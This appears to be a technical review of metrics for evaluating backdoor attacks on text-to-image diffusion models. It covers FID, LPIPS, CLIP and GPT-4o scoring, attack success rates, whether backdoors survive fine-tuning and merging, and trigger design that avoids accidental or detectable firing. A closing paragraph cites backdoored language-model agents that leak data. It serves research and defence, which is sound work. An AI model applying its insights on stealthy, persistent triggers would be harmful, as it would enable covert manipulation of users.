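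$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_X - \mu_Y \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_X + \Sigma_Y - 2(\Sigma_X \Sigma_Y)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the average features differ, and the trace term (the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) grows when the features' spread or correlations differ. FID is zero when the means and covariances agree.

FID is calculated from the generated images without their captions. If a model's 10,000 images were shuffled so that nearly every caption got the wrong one, its FID would stay the same. The score also depends heavily on the reference set. COCO contains photographs, so a model that drifts towards paintings will usually score worse, whether or not its users mind.

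FID also depends on the number of images. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that an FID from $N$ images is off by roughly $K/N$, where $K$ depends on the generator. Two GANs with the same architecture, trained separately, swapped ranks as $N$ changed. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared real photographs with others from the same dataset and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. For Stable Diffusion, *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) found that a reliable estimate takes more than 20,000 images, twice the usual number in backdoor papers. The error is probably similar for a model and a lightly altered copy of it, so much of it should cancel when an evaluator compares the two, but this is not guaranteed.

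According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), common image-processing libraries introduce artifacts when they resize images, and such processing choices can change FID drastically. The clean-fid library standardizes these choices.

FIDs from different papers are nearly impossible to compare. Zhai and colleagues reported an FID of 12.75 for BadT2I's dog-to-cat model, but Lin and colleagues measured 17.95, using clean-fid and the same 10,000 captions. Zhai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Lin and colleagues used 1.5, and other settings may have differed. The gap of 5.2 points is about eleven times the largest difference that Zhai and colleagues found between any backdoored model and the clean one.

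### Why rare failures almost vanish

With a single feature, the squared Fréchet distance is just $(\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2 + (\sigma_X-\sigma_Y)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose that the feature follows $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ for clean images. After an attack, 99% of the outputs still do, but the other 1% collapse to the value 3. The mean rises to 0.03 and the standard deviation to about 1.039, so

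$$0.03^2 + 0.039^2 \approx 0.0024 .$$

The score would be the same if every output moved by 0.049, which nobody would notice. If 10% of outputs collapsed instead of 1%, the score would be about 0.185, or 77 times as large. FID is therefore much better at detecting common failures than rare ones, and a backdoor that occasionally spoils the output for an ordinary prompt can barely change the score.

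A paired comparison, which gives both models the same prompt and starting noise, is more sensitive. Suppose the collapse in the example affects inputs at random and leaves the rest unchanged. The average squared difference between paired outputs is then $0.01 \times (9+1) = 0.10$, about 40 times the Fréchet distance. The pairs also show which prompts failed.

### LPIPS and the CLIP score

The standard paired measure is LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two images. It runs both through a pretrained network and compares the features at every location in several layers:

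$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\right) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the feature vector at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, scaled to length one, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ come from human judgments of which images look alike. Identical images have a distance of zero.

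LPIPS measures how much an image has changed, not how much worse it is. If the original model drew a dog facing right and the backdoored model draws an equally good one facing left, LPIPS will be high even though the user has lost nothing. An average LPIPS also doesn't show how the change is distributed across images. A mean of 0.18 could come from a slight change to every image or a drastic change to a third of them, so it would help if papers also reported the highest few per cent of scores.

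The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, gives matching images and texts similar embeddings. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the generated image. Lin and colleagues average it over 1,000 COCO prompts. Computing it requires neither real photographs nor the clean model, and unlike FID, it would detect a model that produced the same images but for the wrong prompts.

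However, CLIP score can change little even when an image shows the wrong subject. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, tested whether a low CLIP score could identify a triggered image. With a dog-to-cat backdoor, the similarity to the user's prompt fell only from 0.3206 to 0.3046, although the image showed the wrong animal. If one in ten clean dog prompts produced a cat with the same drop in score, the average over all dog prompts would fall by just 0.0016. The drop would be even smaller over a broad sample of COCO captions, most of which don't mention dogs.

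Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, argue that this kind of averaging explains why earlier papers found so little damage. They studied a Rickrolling backdoor whose target is the black-and-white style. Given the clean prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", the backdoored model produced a colour picture. To measure such failures, they wrote 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white images in various words and 120 that used neutral words such as "studio photo". For each prompt $x$ they generated one image with each model from the same random seed and took the difference in CLIP score:

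$$\Delta s(x) = s(x, I_{\text{backdoored}}) - s(x, I_{\text{clean}})$$

The scores for black-and-white prompts fell by as much as 0.10, about a third, while those for neutral prompts barely changed. The difference between the groups was statistically significant ($t = -3.61$, $p < 0.001$).

The evidence for damage near a target object is much weaker. With "dog" as the target, dog-related and unrelated prompts did not differ significantly ($p = 0.83$). Chen and Zhu point to severe failures among the worst-affected prompts, but the gap there is tiny. The worst 5% of dog-related prompts lost at least 0.0261, compared with 0.0229 for unrelated prompts, and at the worst 1% the unrelated prompts lost more. An evaluator should still test prompts close to the target separately, because it takes little extra work and the style result shows that a general average can miss this kind of damage.

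### Scoring by question and answer

The multimodal model in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues is OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of the scores they compute with it is ACC, the accuracy of images from clean prompts. The calculation has three steps, and their instructions to GPT-4o illustrate them with the prompt "Three black dogs running on the beach":

1. GPT-4o extracts the objects and their descriptions from the prompt: dog, three dogs, three black dogs, beach.
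2. It turns each item into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this image contain three dogs?", and answers it from the image.
3. It divides the number of "yes" answers by the number of questions. If the image contains three dogs but they are brown and there is no beach, the answers are yes, yes, no and no, and the score is 50%.

This is far more specific than a CLIP score, and a reader can look up which detail was wrong. But because the questions overlap, some mistakes lower the score more than others. An image of three black cats on a beach would score 25%, because getting the animal wrong fails three questions, whereas one of three black dogs in a car park would score 75%.

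GPT-4o also writes new questions each time it grades an image, so two models' images for the same caption may be graded on different questions. This adds noise to the comparison. Writing one list of questions per caption in advance and using it for both models would remove that problem. The judge can also be wrong about what an image shows, and scores from different judges are not interchangeable.

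Human raters avoid some of these difficulties, but papers use few raters. *Awakening the Hydra* reports clean accuracy as judged by humans, using 100 images per model and one annotator per image. If the true accuracy is 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so this test would reveal severe damage to a model but not slight damage.

### Where the metrics disagree

The benchmark by Lin and colleagues applies all of these measures to five attacks that replace a dog with a cat. The table shows the attacks' results on clean prompts, from the February 2025 version. CLIP scores are multiplied by 100. "Classifier accuracy" is the share of images that a conventional image classifier assigns to the object in the prompt.

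| Attack | FID ↓ | LPIPS ↓ | CLIP score ↑ | GPT-4o accuracy (%) ↑ | Classifier accuracy (%) ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 19.25 | 0.1745 | 27.02 | 83.41 | 52.40 |
| BadT2I | 17.95 | 0.2133 | 27.30 | 83.94 | 54.00 |
| Textual inversion | 18.44 | 0.0055 | 27.36 | 84.27 | 51.70 |
| DreamBooth | 38.25 | 0.5877 | 24.37 | 70.87 | 48.50 |
| EvilEdit | 17.67 | 0.1783 | 27.32 | 83.01 | 49.20 |

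DreamBooth does worst in every column. When an attack does serious damage, the choice of metric hardly matters.

For the other four methods, the choice of metric matters a lot. Textual inversion and EvilEdit have similar FIDs, 18.44 and 17.67, but EvilEdit's LPIPS is 32 times as high. BadT2I has the second-best FID and the second-worst LPIPS. EvilEdit and BadT2I change the individual images but keep the overall quality of the set about the same.

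Textual inversion's low LPIPS is expected because the attack only adds a word and, as Chen and Zhu note, leaves the text encoder frozen. A prompt without that word passes through the same weights as before, so the image should be the same. A mean of 0.0055 could also arise if one image in a hundred changed as much as the average DreamBooth image, but the unchanged weights make that less likely.

The table has no row for the clean model, but textual inversion barely alters clean images, so its row should be close to what the clean model would have scored. If so, the clean model fails about 16% of GPT-4o's questions, and the 83% to 84% scored by the milder attacks reflects the limits of Stable Diffusion 1.5 far more than damage from a backdoor. The clean model would also score only about 52% on the classifier, below BadT2I, and would have a worse FID than both EvilEdit and BadT2I.

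### Why FID can improve after an attack

Zhai and colleagues measured the clean model directly and found the same thing with their dog-to-cat backdoor:

| Type of target | Target | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 12.97 |
| Patch | Landscape image | 13.00 |
| | Smiling face | 13.30 |
| | Letter M | 13.44 |
| Object | Dog to cat | 12.75 |
| | Motorbike to bike | 12.95 |
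| Style | Black-and-white photo | 13.16 |
| | Watercolour painting | 13.25 |
| | Oil painting | 13.16 |

They suggest that patches alter the pixel-level distribution of generated images, whereas an object backdoor has the least effect on the model's semantics. That could explain why the object backdoors score better than the patches, but not why one object backdoor scores better than no backdoor.

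One reason is that FID measures the distance to COCO photographs, not to the clean model. The clean model doesn't match those photographs perfectly, so a change in almost any direction might bring it closer. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the real photographs follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and the clean model follows $\mathcal{N}(-0.2, 1)$, which gives a distance of 0.040. If 1% of the model's outputs then collapse to the value 3, as before, the mean rises to −0.168 and the distance falls to 0.030, so the score improves by a quarter even though the model has become worse.

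Chance may account for the rest. When Chong and Forsyth repeated the FID calculation 50 times for each of five GANs, using 50,000 images each time, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.06. They showed that the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so with 10,000 images the standard deviation would be about 0.1 for one model's score and about 0.15 for the difference between two models. Stable Diffusion may behave differently, and giving both models the same starting noise would reduce the variation. Still, a difference of 0.22 between single measurements is weak evidence of any real change, let alone an improvement.

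The table does support the more modest claim that none of these backdoors seriously damaged the set of clean images as a whole. FID does react to severe damage. When Zhai and colleagues ran the prompts through a filter that deletes suspicious words, the backdoored model's FID rose to 18.86 at the strictest setting. Prolonged training had little effect by comparison. Object and style backdoors showed no decline in quality up to 16,000 steps, and the patch backdoor showed a slight one.

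### Separating the backdoor from the extra training

Most attacks fine-tune the model, which changes it even without a backdoor. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the backdoor, an evaluator needs to fine-tune a copy of the clean model on the same images, with the same number of steps, learning rate and loss, but with correct captions and no trigger paired with a target. The difference between this copy and the original is the effect of fine-tuning, and the difference between this copy and the backdoored model is the effect of the backdoor.

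DreamBooth's poor scores in the benchmark came from fine-tuning the model's weights on very little data (Lin and colleagues list a usage of six). Teaching the model a harmless concept from so few examples might do just as much damage. Measuring how much of the damage is due to the backdoor requires a comparison run on the same pictures with correct labels.

BadT2I's object attack needs a slightly different control. Both parts of its loss compare the model with a frozen clean copy, so training with correct captions and no trigger would change nothing, because the two would already agree. A better control would keep the trigger but train the model to ignore it, so that the triggered dog prompt still produces a dog. Because the loss rewards agreement with the clean copy and not with the training photographs, learning from attractive photographs cannot explain the low FID. It cannot explain EvilEdit's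 FID either, because EvilEdit edits the weights without training data.

Chen and Zhu included a control, a clean text encoder fine-tuned on ordinary images and captions, and its CLIP scores barely changed. But they tested it on general prompts, not the black-and-white prompts that the backdoored model handled worse. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning would also have made the model worse at handling "black and white". Testing the control on both groups of prompts would answer this.

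### Criticisms of FID and the proposed replacements

Apart from the problems with sample size, FID can score worse images as better. Jayasumana and colleagues compared two versions of Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its pictures in steps. One ran all its steps and the other stopped early, with the same random seeds. Three raters judged each pair of images from 1,633 prompts, and a majority preferred the full version in 92.5% of cases. Yet FID, where lower is better, was 21.40 for the full version and 18.42 for the one that stopped early. In another test, they corrupted the full version's images by replacing a fifth of the codes in a compressed representation with random ones. The pictures looked clearly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, a spurious gain 15 times as large as the FID improvement for BadT2I.

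Critics of FID fault its features as well as its formula. Inception-v3 was trained on photographs with one prominent object each, so its features are poorly suited to judging scenes that combine several objects. The features also aren't normally distributed, although the formula relies on a normal approximation. The formula compares only means and covariances, so two sets that match on both are at distance zero even if they otherwise look nothing alike. For example, a feature that is −1 or +1 with equal probability is at distance zero from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. Chen's paper *What FID Hides* gives an extreme example. It starts from random noise and adjusts 512 small images until their Inception mean and covariance match those of real photographs. The images still look like noise, but their FID is 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs.

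Several replacements address different parts of the problem:

- **FID∞**, from Chong and Forsyth, computes FID at several sample sizes and extrapolates to infinitely many images. It removes most of the sample-size error but keeps the other weaknesses, and in the Muse comparison it also favoured the worse version.
- **CMMD**, from Jayasumana and colleagues, replaces Inception features with CLIP embeddings and the Fréchet distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which doesn't assume normality. It agreed with the raters on Muse.
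- **MIND**, which Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, propose, projects the features onto many random directions. For each direction it sorts the real and generated values, pairs them by rank and averages the squared gaps. Its results with 5,000 images track those of FID with 50,000.
- **ZID**, from *What FID Hides*, combines six statistics and gives a $p$-value for whether the two sets differ. It can also indicate whether the generated images are too varied or not varied enough. It scored the noise images at 17.2 and real photographs at 0.86, where higher means further from the reference.

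The four replacements help only partly with rare failures. Berthet and colleagues mixed 1% to 10% of celebrity faces into a set of ImageNet pictures and checked how often each metric put the mixtures in the right order. With 5,000 images or more, MIND and a metric based on the maximum mean discrepancy did equally well, and FID did worse. CMMD also dilutes rare failures. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the outputs collapses and the rest match the reference, its expected value is exactly $\varepsilon^2$ times its value when all outputs collapse, so a 1% failure rate produces one ten-thousandth of that value. None of the four compares an image with its own prompt or with the clean model's version, so they can supplement LPIPS and question-and-answer scoring but not replace them.

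Backdoor papers have so far mostly used the older measures. Chen and colleagues, whose attack uses a meaning as its trigger, report FID on 5,000 COCO captions, along with LPIPS and a clean CLIP score. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) uses the same three measures. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) reports FID and a clean CLIP score, and uses a vision-language model's answers to questions only to judge triggered images. *Awakening the Hydra* adds an aesthetics score to FID and clean accuracy. Neither these papers nor the benchmark by Lin and colleagues lists CMMD among its metrics, although CMMD has been available since 2024. Researchers in other areas have begun to use it. For example, *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), which is about making diffusion models faster, reports it alongside FID. MIND and ZID appeared in May and August 2026, too late for most of these papers to use.

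## Measuring how reliably the trigger works

A trigger's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs whose output contains the target. The score depends on how the images are judged, which can be by a rule about pixels, a classifier, a general-purpose model or a person. Papers use all of these methods and call every result ASR, so two scores for the same attack can differ by tens of percentage points even when both are measured correctly.

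### Pixel thresholds for fixed pictures

When the backdoor's target is a single fixed picture, success can be measured by setting a threshold on the mean squared error (MSE) between the generated image and the target. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts a triggered image as a success if its MSE is below 0.05. The paper studies how merging two diffusion models by averaging their weights affects a backdoor, and it proposes a merging method that shrinks suspicious contributions.

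A threshold is easy to apply and repeatable, but it reduces a gradual change to a yes or a no. In one of their tests on face generators, the target was a picture of a hat and the ASR was 0%, but the mean MSE was 0.069 and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, was 0.57. Outputs that didn't resemble the hat at all had an MSE of about 0.25 and an SSIM near zero. The images in this test therefore probably looked much like the hat, and many of them could have counted as successes with a threshold of 0.08.

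The threshold also depends on how pixel values are scaled. Stretching the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] doubles every difference, which quadruples the MSE. Pixel error also rises when the target is shifted by a few pixels, even though a person would still recognize it at once. *BadBlocks* (2025), an attack on text-to-image models, instead uses LPIPS and SSIM to assess success. LPIPS is less sensitive to small shifts, but any yes-or-no judgment still needs a cut-off.

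A triggered model can fail to match the target and still not draw a normal picture. After Zhang and colleagues applied their defence to small-image generators, the mean MSE from the hat was 0.2406 in all 24 runs, across four attacks and three random seeds. Varied pictures would be unlikely to give the same four digits every time, so the triggered runs probably all ended in much the same image. The trigger may therefore still have spoiled the output, even though the hat no longer appeared.

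### Classifiers

Many different images can correctly show an object or style, so Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier for each type of BadT2I backdoor. For patches, they added the patch to COCO photographs and trained a network to tell the altered photographs from the rest. For object swaps, they trained one to distinguish COCO photographs of the two objects, such as dogs and cats. For styles, they trained one on images that Stable Diffusion generated from captions with and without the style words. The classifiers were over 95% accurate for patches and styles and over 90% accurate for objects.

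The object classifier was trained on real photographs, so it may be less accurate on generated images. It also has only two labels, so an image with both a dog and a cat, or with no animal, is still counted as one or the other. Lin and colleagues add that training a new classifier for every target is slow and inflexible.

The EvilEdit paper used a ready-made classifier, a vision transformer (ViT) that assigns each image a label from a fixed list. Lin and colleagues also use a ViT in their benchmark. Because the labels are often more specific than the target, they collect every label that belongs to the target and count a success when the ViT's label is among them. Each image gets only one label, so if the target is a cat and the ViT labels an image of a cat in an umbrella "umbrella", the image counts as a failure.

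### CLIP thresholds and yes-or-no questions

In *Awakening the Hydra*, an image counts as a success if its CLIP similarity to the target text exceeds a threshold, the 25th percentile of the similarities for clean images. A quarter of the clean images used to set the threshold therefore fall below it. But the clean model passes the same test 94% to 96% of the time on ordinary prompts, so the threshold probably came from a rather different set of images.

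The paper also reports human judgments, which usually agree with the CLIP scores within a few points. One exception is an attack called BAGM with 250 planted concepts, tested on ImageNet prompts, where people found the target in 59.4% of images and CLIP in 79.2%. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, even with only 100 images in the human sample. For VillanDiffusion, people never found the target, while CLIP found it in up to 2% of images. EvilEdit's scores are identical to the last digit on all three datasets, so they count as one measurement at most.

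The benchmark by Lin and colleagues uses GPT-4o for both its question-and-answer scoring and ASR. For the dog-to-cat attack, GPT-4o answers a single question, "Does this image contain any cat?" This method works for almost any target without new training and can handle several objects in one image. However, it doesn't check whether the dog is gone, so a dog beside a cat counts as a successful replacement. The instructions also include the trigger and the intended target, which might bias GPT-4o towards "yes" in doubtful cases. An evaluator could check for this bias by mixing in clean images without identifying them.

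### How much the judge matters

Lin and colleagues scored the same five dog-to-cat attacks with both judges:

| Attack | ASR by ViT (%) | ASR by GPT-4o (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.4 | 96.8 | 1.4 |
| Textual inversion | 76.3 | 88.7 | 12.4 |
| DreamBooth | 43.3 | 51.3 | 8.0 |
| EvilEdit | 37.1 | 61.1 | 24.0 |
| BadT2I | 24.8 | 40.3 | 15.5 |

The choice of judge even changes the ranking, since EvilEdit is behind DreamBooth according to the ViT and ahead of it according to GPT-4o.

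The differences are probably largest for images with the most content besides the cat. This version of Rickrolling replaces the whole prompt with "A photo of a cat", which suits a classifier that gives one label per image. EvilEdit and BadT2I keep most of the scene, so the ViT is more likely to label something else. The benchmark's accuracy scores showed that even on clean prompts, the ViT's label matches the requested object only about half the time. EvilEdit's ASR of 37.1% therefore doesn't mean that the attack failed in the other 62.9% of cases.

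Lin and colleagues take the higher GPT-4o scores as a sign that GPT-4o uses more of the image. That is plausible, but a more lenient judge would also give higher scores. Having people label a few hundred of the same images would show which judge is more accurate for each attack.

### Differences in the model and the prompts

The 15.5-point difference between BadT2I's two scores comes from the judge, because the backdoored model, trigger and target are the same. Zhai and colleagues reported an ASR of 65.8% for their dog-to-cat attack, which is 25.5 points above the GPT-4o score. That gap can't be attributed to the judge alone, because they used both their own classifier and, as in the FID comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5.

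The training may also have differed. Both teams trained for 8,000 steps and used a zero-width space as the trigger, but Zhai and colleagues used batches of 16 images. The benchmark's settings list batches of one, combined over four passes, which makes four images per update if it ran on a single graphics processor. In that case, its version of BadT2I learned from only a quarter as many images (counting repeats) and may be a weaker backdoor. Running both judges on the images from both models would separate these explanations.

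Figures for BadT2I also vary between papers. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 69.4% for BadT2I and 99.3% for its own attack. Chen and colleagues report 53.6% for BadT2I and 100% for EvilEdit, but they don't name the judge behind these figures in their list of metrics. Ranking all these numbers together would mostly compare experimental set-ups.

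The base model can matter more than the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge throughout, Lin and colleagues found the following changes when they moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0:

- BadT2I's object attack fell from 40.3% to 8.3%.
- DreamBooth fell from 51.3% to 4.4%.
- EvilEdit fell from 61.1% to 52.6%.
- BadT2I's style attack barely changed, from 91.3% to 89.8%.

They suggest that version 2.0 is more robust because it was trained on more diverse data. The attacks may also need different training settings on that version. Two other rows of this comparison, for textual inversion and BadT2I's patch attack, have identical pairs of triggered scores on version 2.0, so at least one of the pairs is probably a copying error.

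The trigger's position in the prompt also affects how reliably it works. In *Awakening the Hydra*, the human-judged ASR was 98.8% when the trigger came directly before the word it was meant to change, but 88.7% when it came at the end of the prompt. An attacker who controls the prompt can choose the best position, but the lower figure may be more realistic if ordinary users are supposed to set off the backdoor without knowing it.

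### How many images are enough

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR from a small sample is uncertain. Suppose that 97 of 100 triggered images contain the target, so $\hat p = 0.97$ and $n = 100$. The textbook 95% margin of error, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a range of 93.7% to 100.3%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

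In this case the numerator is $0.9892 \pm 0.0386$ and the denominator is 1.0384, so the interval runs from about 91.5% to 99.0%. With 970 successes in 1,000, it would run from 95.7% to 97.9%. Even 100 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate as low as 96.3%.

This formula assumes that the images are independent, but several images from the same prompt usually aren't. If a prompt works with one random seed, it will probably work with the next. When an evaluator makes $m$ images from each prompt and the outcomes within a prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, a total of $N$ images carries about as much information as

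$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 prompts, ten images each and $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 images are worth only about 182. New prompts are therefore usually more informative than new seeds for old prompts.

Chen and colleagues tested their attack on 100 GPT-5-written prompts that they hadn't used to plant the backdoor. Across six random seeds, the ASR was 99.8% to 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.3% to 100% on the larger SDXL, which is strong evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky seed. But the test prompts were all variations on the meaning that served as the trigger, so more seeds would add little evidence about other triggers. The test on five trigger-target pairs is more useful for that. Its ASR was at least 99.7% on version 1.5 and about 99.0% on SDXL.

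An average over many backdoors can also hide some that fail. *Awakening the Hydra* plants up to 500 pairs of source and target concepts in one model, averages the ASR over each attacker's pairs and then averages over the attackers. With 500 pairs, an ASR of 97.5% could mean that every pair works 97.5% of the time, or that about a dozen never work and the rest always do. The human check can't show which is true, because its sample of 100 images covers at most a fifth of the pairs.

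Zhang and colleagues report more than most. They state the threshold, use three seeds, give the ASR for each seed and condition, and calculate Wilson intervals from the pooled counts. Each seed has 1,024 triggered images for the small-image generators and 256 for the face generators. With their defence, which is meant to bring the ASR to zero, the trigger succeeded in none of the 3,072 images per condition from the small-image generators and none of the 768 from the face generators. The upper limits of the intervals are 0.125% and 0.498% respectively, so the evidence is weaker for faces.

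Zhang and colleagues ran the competing defences with only one seed. Their intervals cover the randomness of the generated images but not the variation between backdoors trained separately with the same method. To measure that variation, an evaluator would have to plant each backdoor several times.

### Subtracting the base rate

An ASR also needs to be compared with the base rate, which is how often the judge finds the target without the trigger. Suppose the judge finds a cat in 10% of the clean model's images for dog prompts, because some prompts mention both animals or because it mistakes some dogs for cats. An ASR of 10% would then be no evidence that the trigger does anything. The base rate should be close to zero when the target is one particular picture. It could be substantial for BadT2I's motorbike-to-bike attack, since street scenes with motorbikes often also contain bicycles.

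One useful control is to run the triggered prompts through the clean model, which shows whether the trigger words produce the target even without a backdoor. Another is to run the same prompts without the trigger through the backdoored model, which shows whether the target appears anyway. Both should use the same random seeds as the main test.

Subtracting the base rate removes the judge's false alarms but not its misses. If the judge recognizes a share $s$ of the images that contain the target and wrongly reports the target in a share $f$ of the others, then

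$$\text{ASR} - \text{base rate} = (s - f)\,(p_{\text{trigger}} - p_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $p_{\text{trigger}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ are the true shares of images with the target. For example, suppose that Zhai and colleagues' object classifier was right about 90% of cats and 90% of dogs, and that the clean model never drew a cat. The base rate would be 10%, and their ASR of 65.8% would exceed it by 55.8 points. Dividing by $s - f = 0.8$ gives a true success rate of about 70%. In this case the plain ASR is slightly too low and the subtracted figure is much too low, so papers should report the base rate and the judge's error rates alongside the ASR.

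Zhai and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *Awakening the Hydra* all leave the clean model's ASR blank in their main tables. Chen and colleagues do report CLIP scores on triggered prompts, 9.63 for the clean model and 28.16 for their backdoored model. The gap shows that the backdoor has a large effect, but it can't replace a base rate from the judge that produced the ASR.

### Whether the backdoor survives further training

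People who download a model often fine-tune it on their own pictures, so a trigger that works at release may fail later. Zhai and colleagues tested this with a BadT2I patch backdoor trained for 4,000 steps. After 10,000 more steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the MSE between the target patch and the corresponding part of the image was still only 0.068.

They didn't report an ASR for this test, and an average error of 0.068 could mean the patch had faded slightly in every image or vanished from some. The test also left out the object and style backdoors, which had lower success rates to begin with. Fine-tuning on ordinary images did remove the patch when the trigger was at the start of some captions, where the attacker had put it. The error then quickly rose to the clean model's level. With the trigger at random positions, the backdoor weakened more slowly. A defender who doesn't know the trigger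 can't use either method.

Later papers measure persistence by ASR. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored model on captioned Pokémon pictures, and the ASR stayed above 90% whether they updated all the weights or only a small LoRA module. Training on such a narrow dataset probably does little to weaken a backdoor unrelated to it, so more varied images would be a harder test. In *Awakening the Hydra*, the ASR declined gradually during fine-tuning, but less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The human-judged ASR of the paper's attack fell from 98.8% to 89.2% after five other attacks on the same model.

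Chen and colleagues also tried pruning the backdoored model. The ASR was 97% at a pruning ratio of 0.3, but fell to 63% at 0.4 and to zero at 0.5. At 0.5, the FID on clean prompts had doubled from 23.8 to 47.5, so pruning removed the backdoor only by badly degrading the model's normal output.

### Merging models and changing the sampler

Merging often damages a backdoor more than fine-tuning does. Zhang and colleagues averaged two models with equal weights, at least one of them backdoored. Without any defence, the ASR fell to zero in 10 of 14 cases. It was 0.2% in another case and between 48% and 100% in the remaining three, which all involved BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging.

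Further training on clean images didn't reliably remove what was left of the backdoor. In one BadMerging case, where only one of the two models had a backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.2%. In another, where both had one, it fell only to 92.2%.

ASR also depends on how the models are combined. Besides averaging the weights, Zhang and colleagues tested a method that keeps both models and combines their noise predictions during sampling. For pairs of small-image generators that both had BadDiffusion backdoors, ASR for the hat was 0% with averaged weights and 98% with combined predictions.

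A user can disable a backdoor by changing the sampler, without changing any weights. When Lin and colleagues replaced the standard DDPM sampler with DDIM, which needs fewer steps, the error between BadDiffusion's output and its target image rose from 0.02 to 0.36. Elijah, a method for removing such backdoors, raised it by the same amount. With DDIM, the clean images also improved, and their FID fell from 18.21 to 14.46. TrojDiff's error stayed at 0.07 with DDIM, while VillanDiffusion's rose from 0.03 to 0.14 with each of three other samplers.

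The cause may be a mismatch between training and sampling. The benchmark trained VillanDiffusion for samplers like DDPM, which add a little fresh noise at every step, whereas DDIM and similar samplers normally add none. VillanDiffusion has a separate training setting for samplers that add no noise, so the benchmark's result doesn't show that an attacker who expected them would fail.

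## Keeping the backdoor from firing by accident

A high attack success rate doesn't show that a backdoor is selective. Selectivity depends on the trigger's breadth, the range of inputs that activate the backdoor. A narrow trigger, such as a single unusual character, rarely appears by accident, but a small edit to the prompt can remove it. A broad trigger, such as a common phrase or a particular meaning, is harder to remove, but ordinary prompts are more likely to come close to it.

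### Common words and rare structures

Few users type rare words, so a rare word seldom activates a backdoor by accident. However, *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) points out that people and detection programs easily notice a word such as "cf". Its attack instead uses look-alike characters or common phrases such as "teddy bear". Innocent users will sometimes type a common phrase, as with "beautiful cat", and activate the backdoor.

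Whether an ordinary user activating the backdoor counts as an accident depends on the attacker's plan. *Backdooring Bias ($B^2$) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attacker who picks pairs of common words so that ordinary users will type them. An attacker who wants to be the only person using the trigger would see such activations as a risk of exposure.

The false trigger rate doesn't cover ordinary prompts that happen to contain the whole trigger. An evaluator can estimate how common these are without generating any images, by counting how often the trigger occurs in a collection of real prompts. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure. They parsed the user-written prompts in DiffusionDB and chose a structure that seldom occurs there. "The cat on the sofa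 sleeps in sunlight" and "A boat near the harbour drifts without power" both have this structure.

They also trained the model to treat those sentences as clean inputs once somebody adds, deletes or moves a word. IBA's trigger therefore works with a wide range of words but a narrow range of grammar, whereas Chen and colleagues' meaning-based trigger works with any grammar but requires particular content. Evaluators therefore have to measure a trigger's breadth separately for each kind of change to a prompt.

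### When part of the trigger is enough

A backdoor can also fire on prompts the attacker didn't intend. Zhai and colleagues tested whether a phrase made of common words could work as a trigger, using "I love diffusion" to make a patch appear in the image. At first, the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only some of the words in the phrase. They then trained the model further to produce normal images for partial phrases and for the full phrase in the wrong position. In the images they show from the retrained model, the patch appears only when the prompt begins with the complete phrase.

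This experiment shows that partial activation can happen and that training can reduce it. Zhai and colleagues give sample images but no rates, so we can't tell how often partial activation still happens. The remedy also makes the trigger more fragile, since moving the phrase to the end of the prompt should now disable it. *Backdooring Bias ($B^2$) into Stable Diffusion Models* uses a similar remedy for its word pairs, with clean training examples that contain only one of the two words.

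Using a longer trigger phrase may in itself reduce accidental activations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a test of backdoored language models on 5,000 ordinary queries. One-word triggers led to false activations on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for two words and 0.1% for five. The ASR was above 94% throughout and improved with length. But the queries were not chosen to contain part of the trigger, so the test would probably have missed most of the problem with "I love diffusion".

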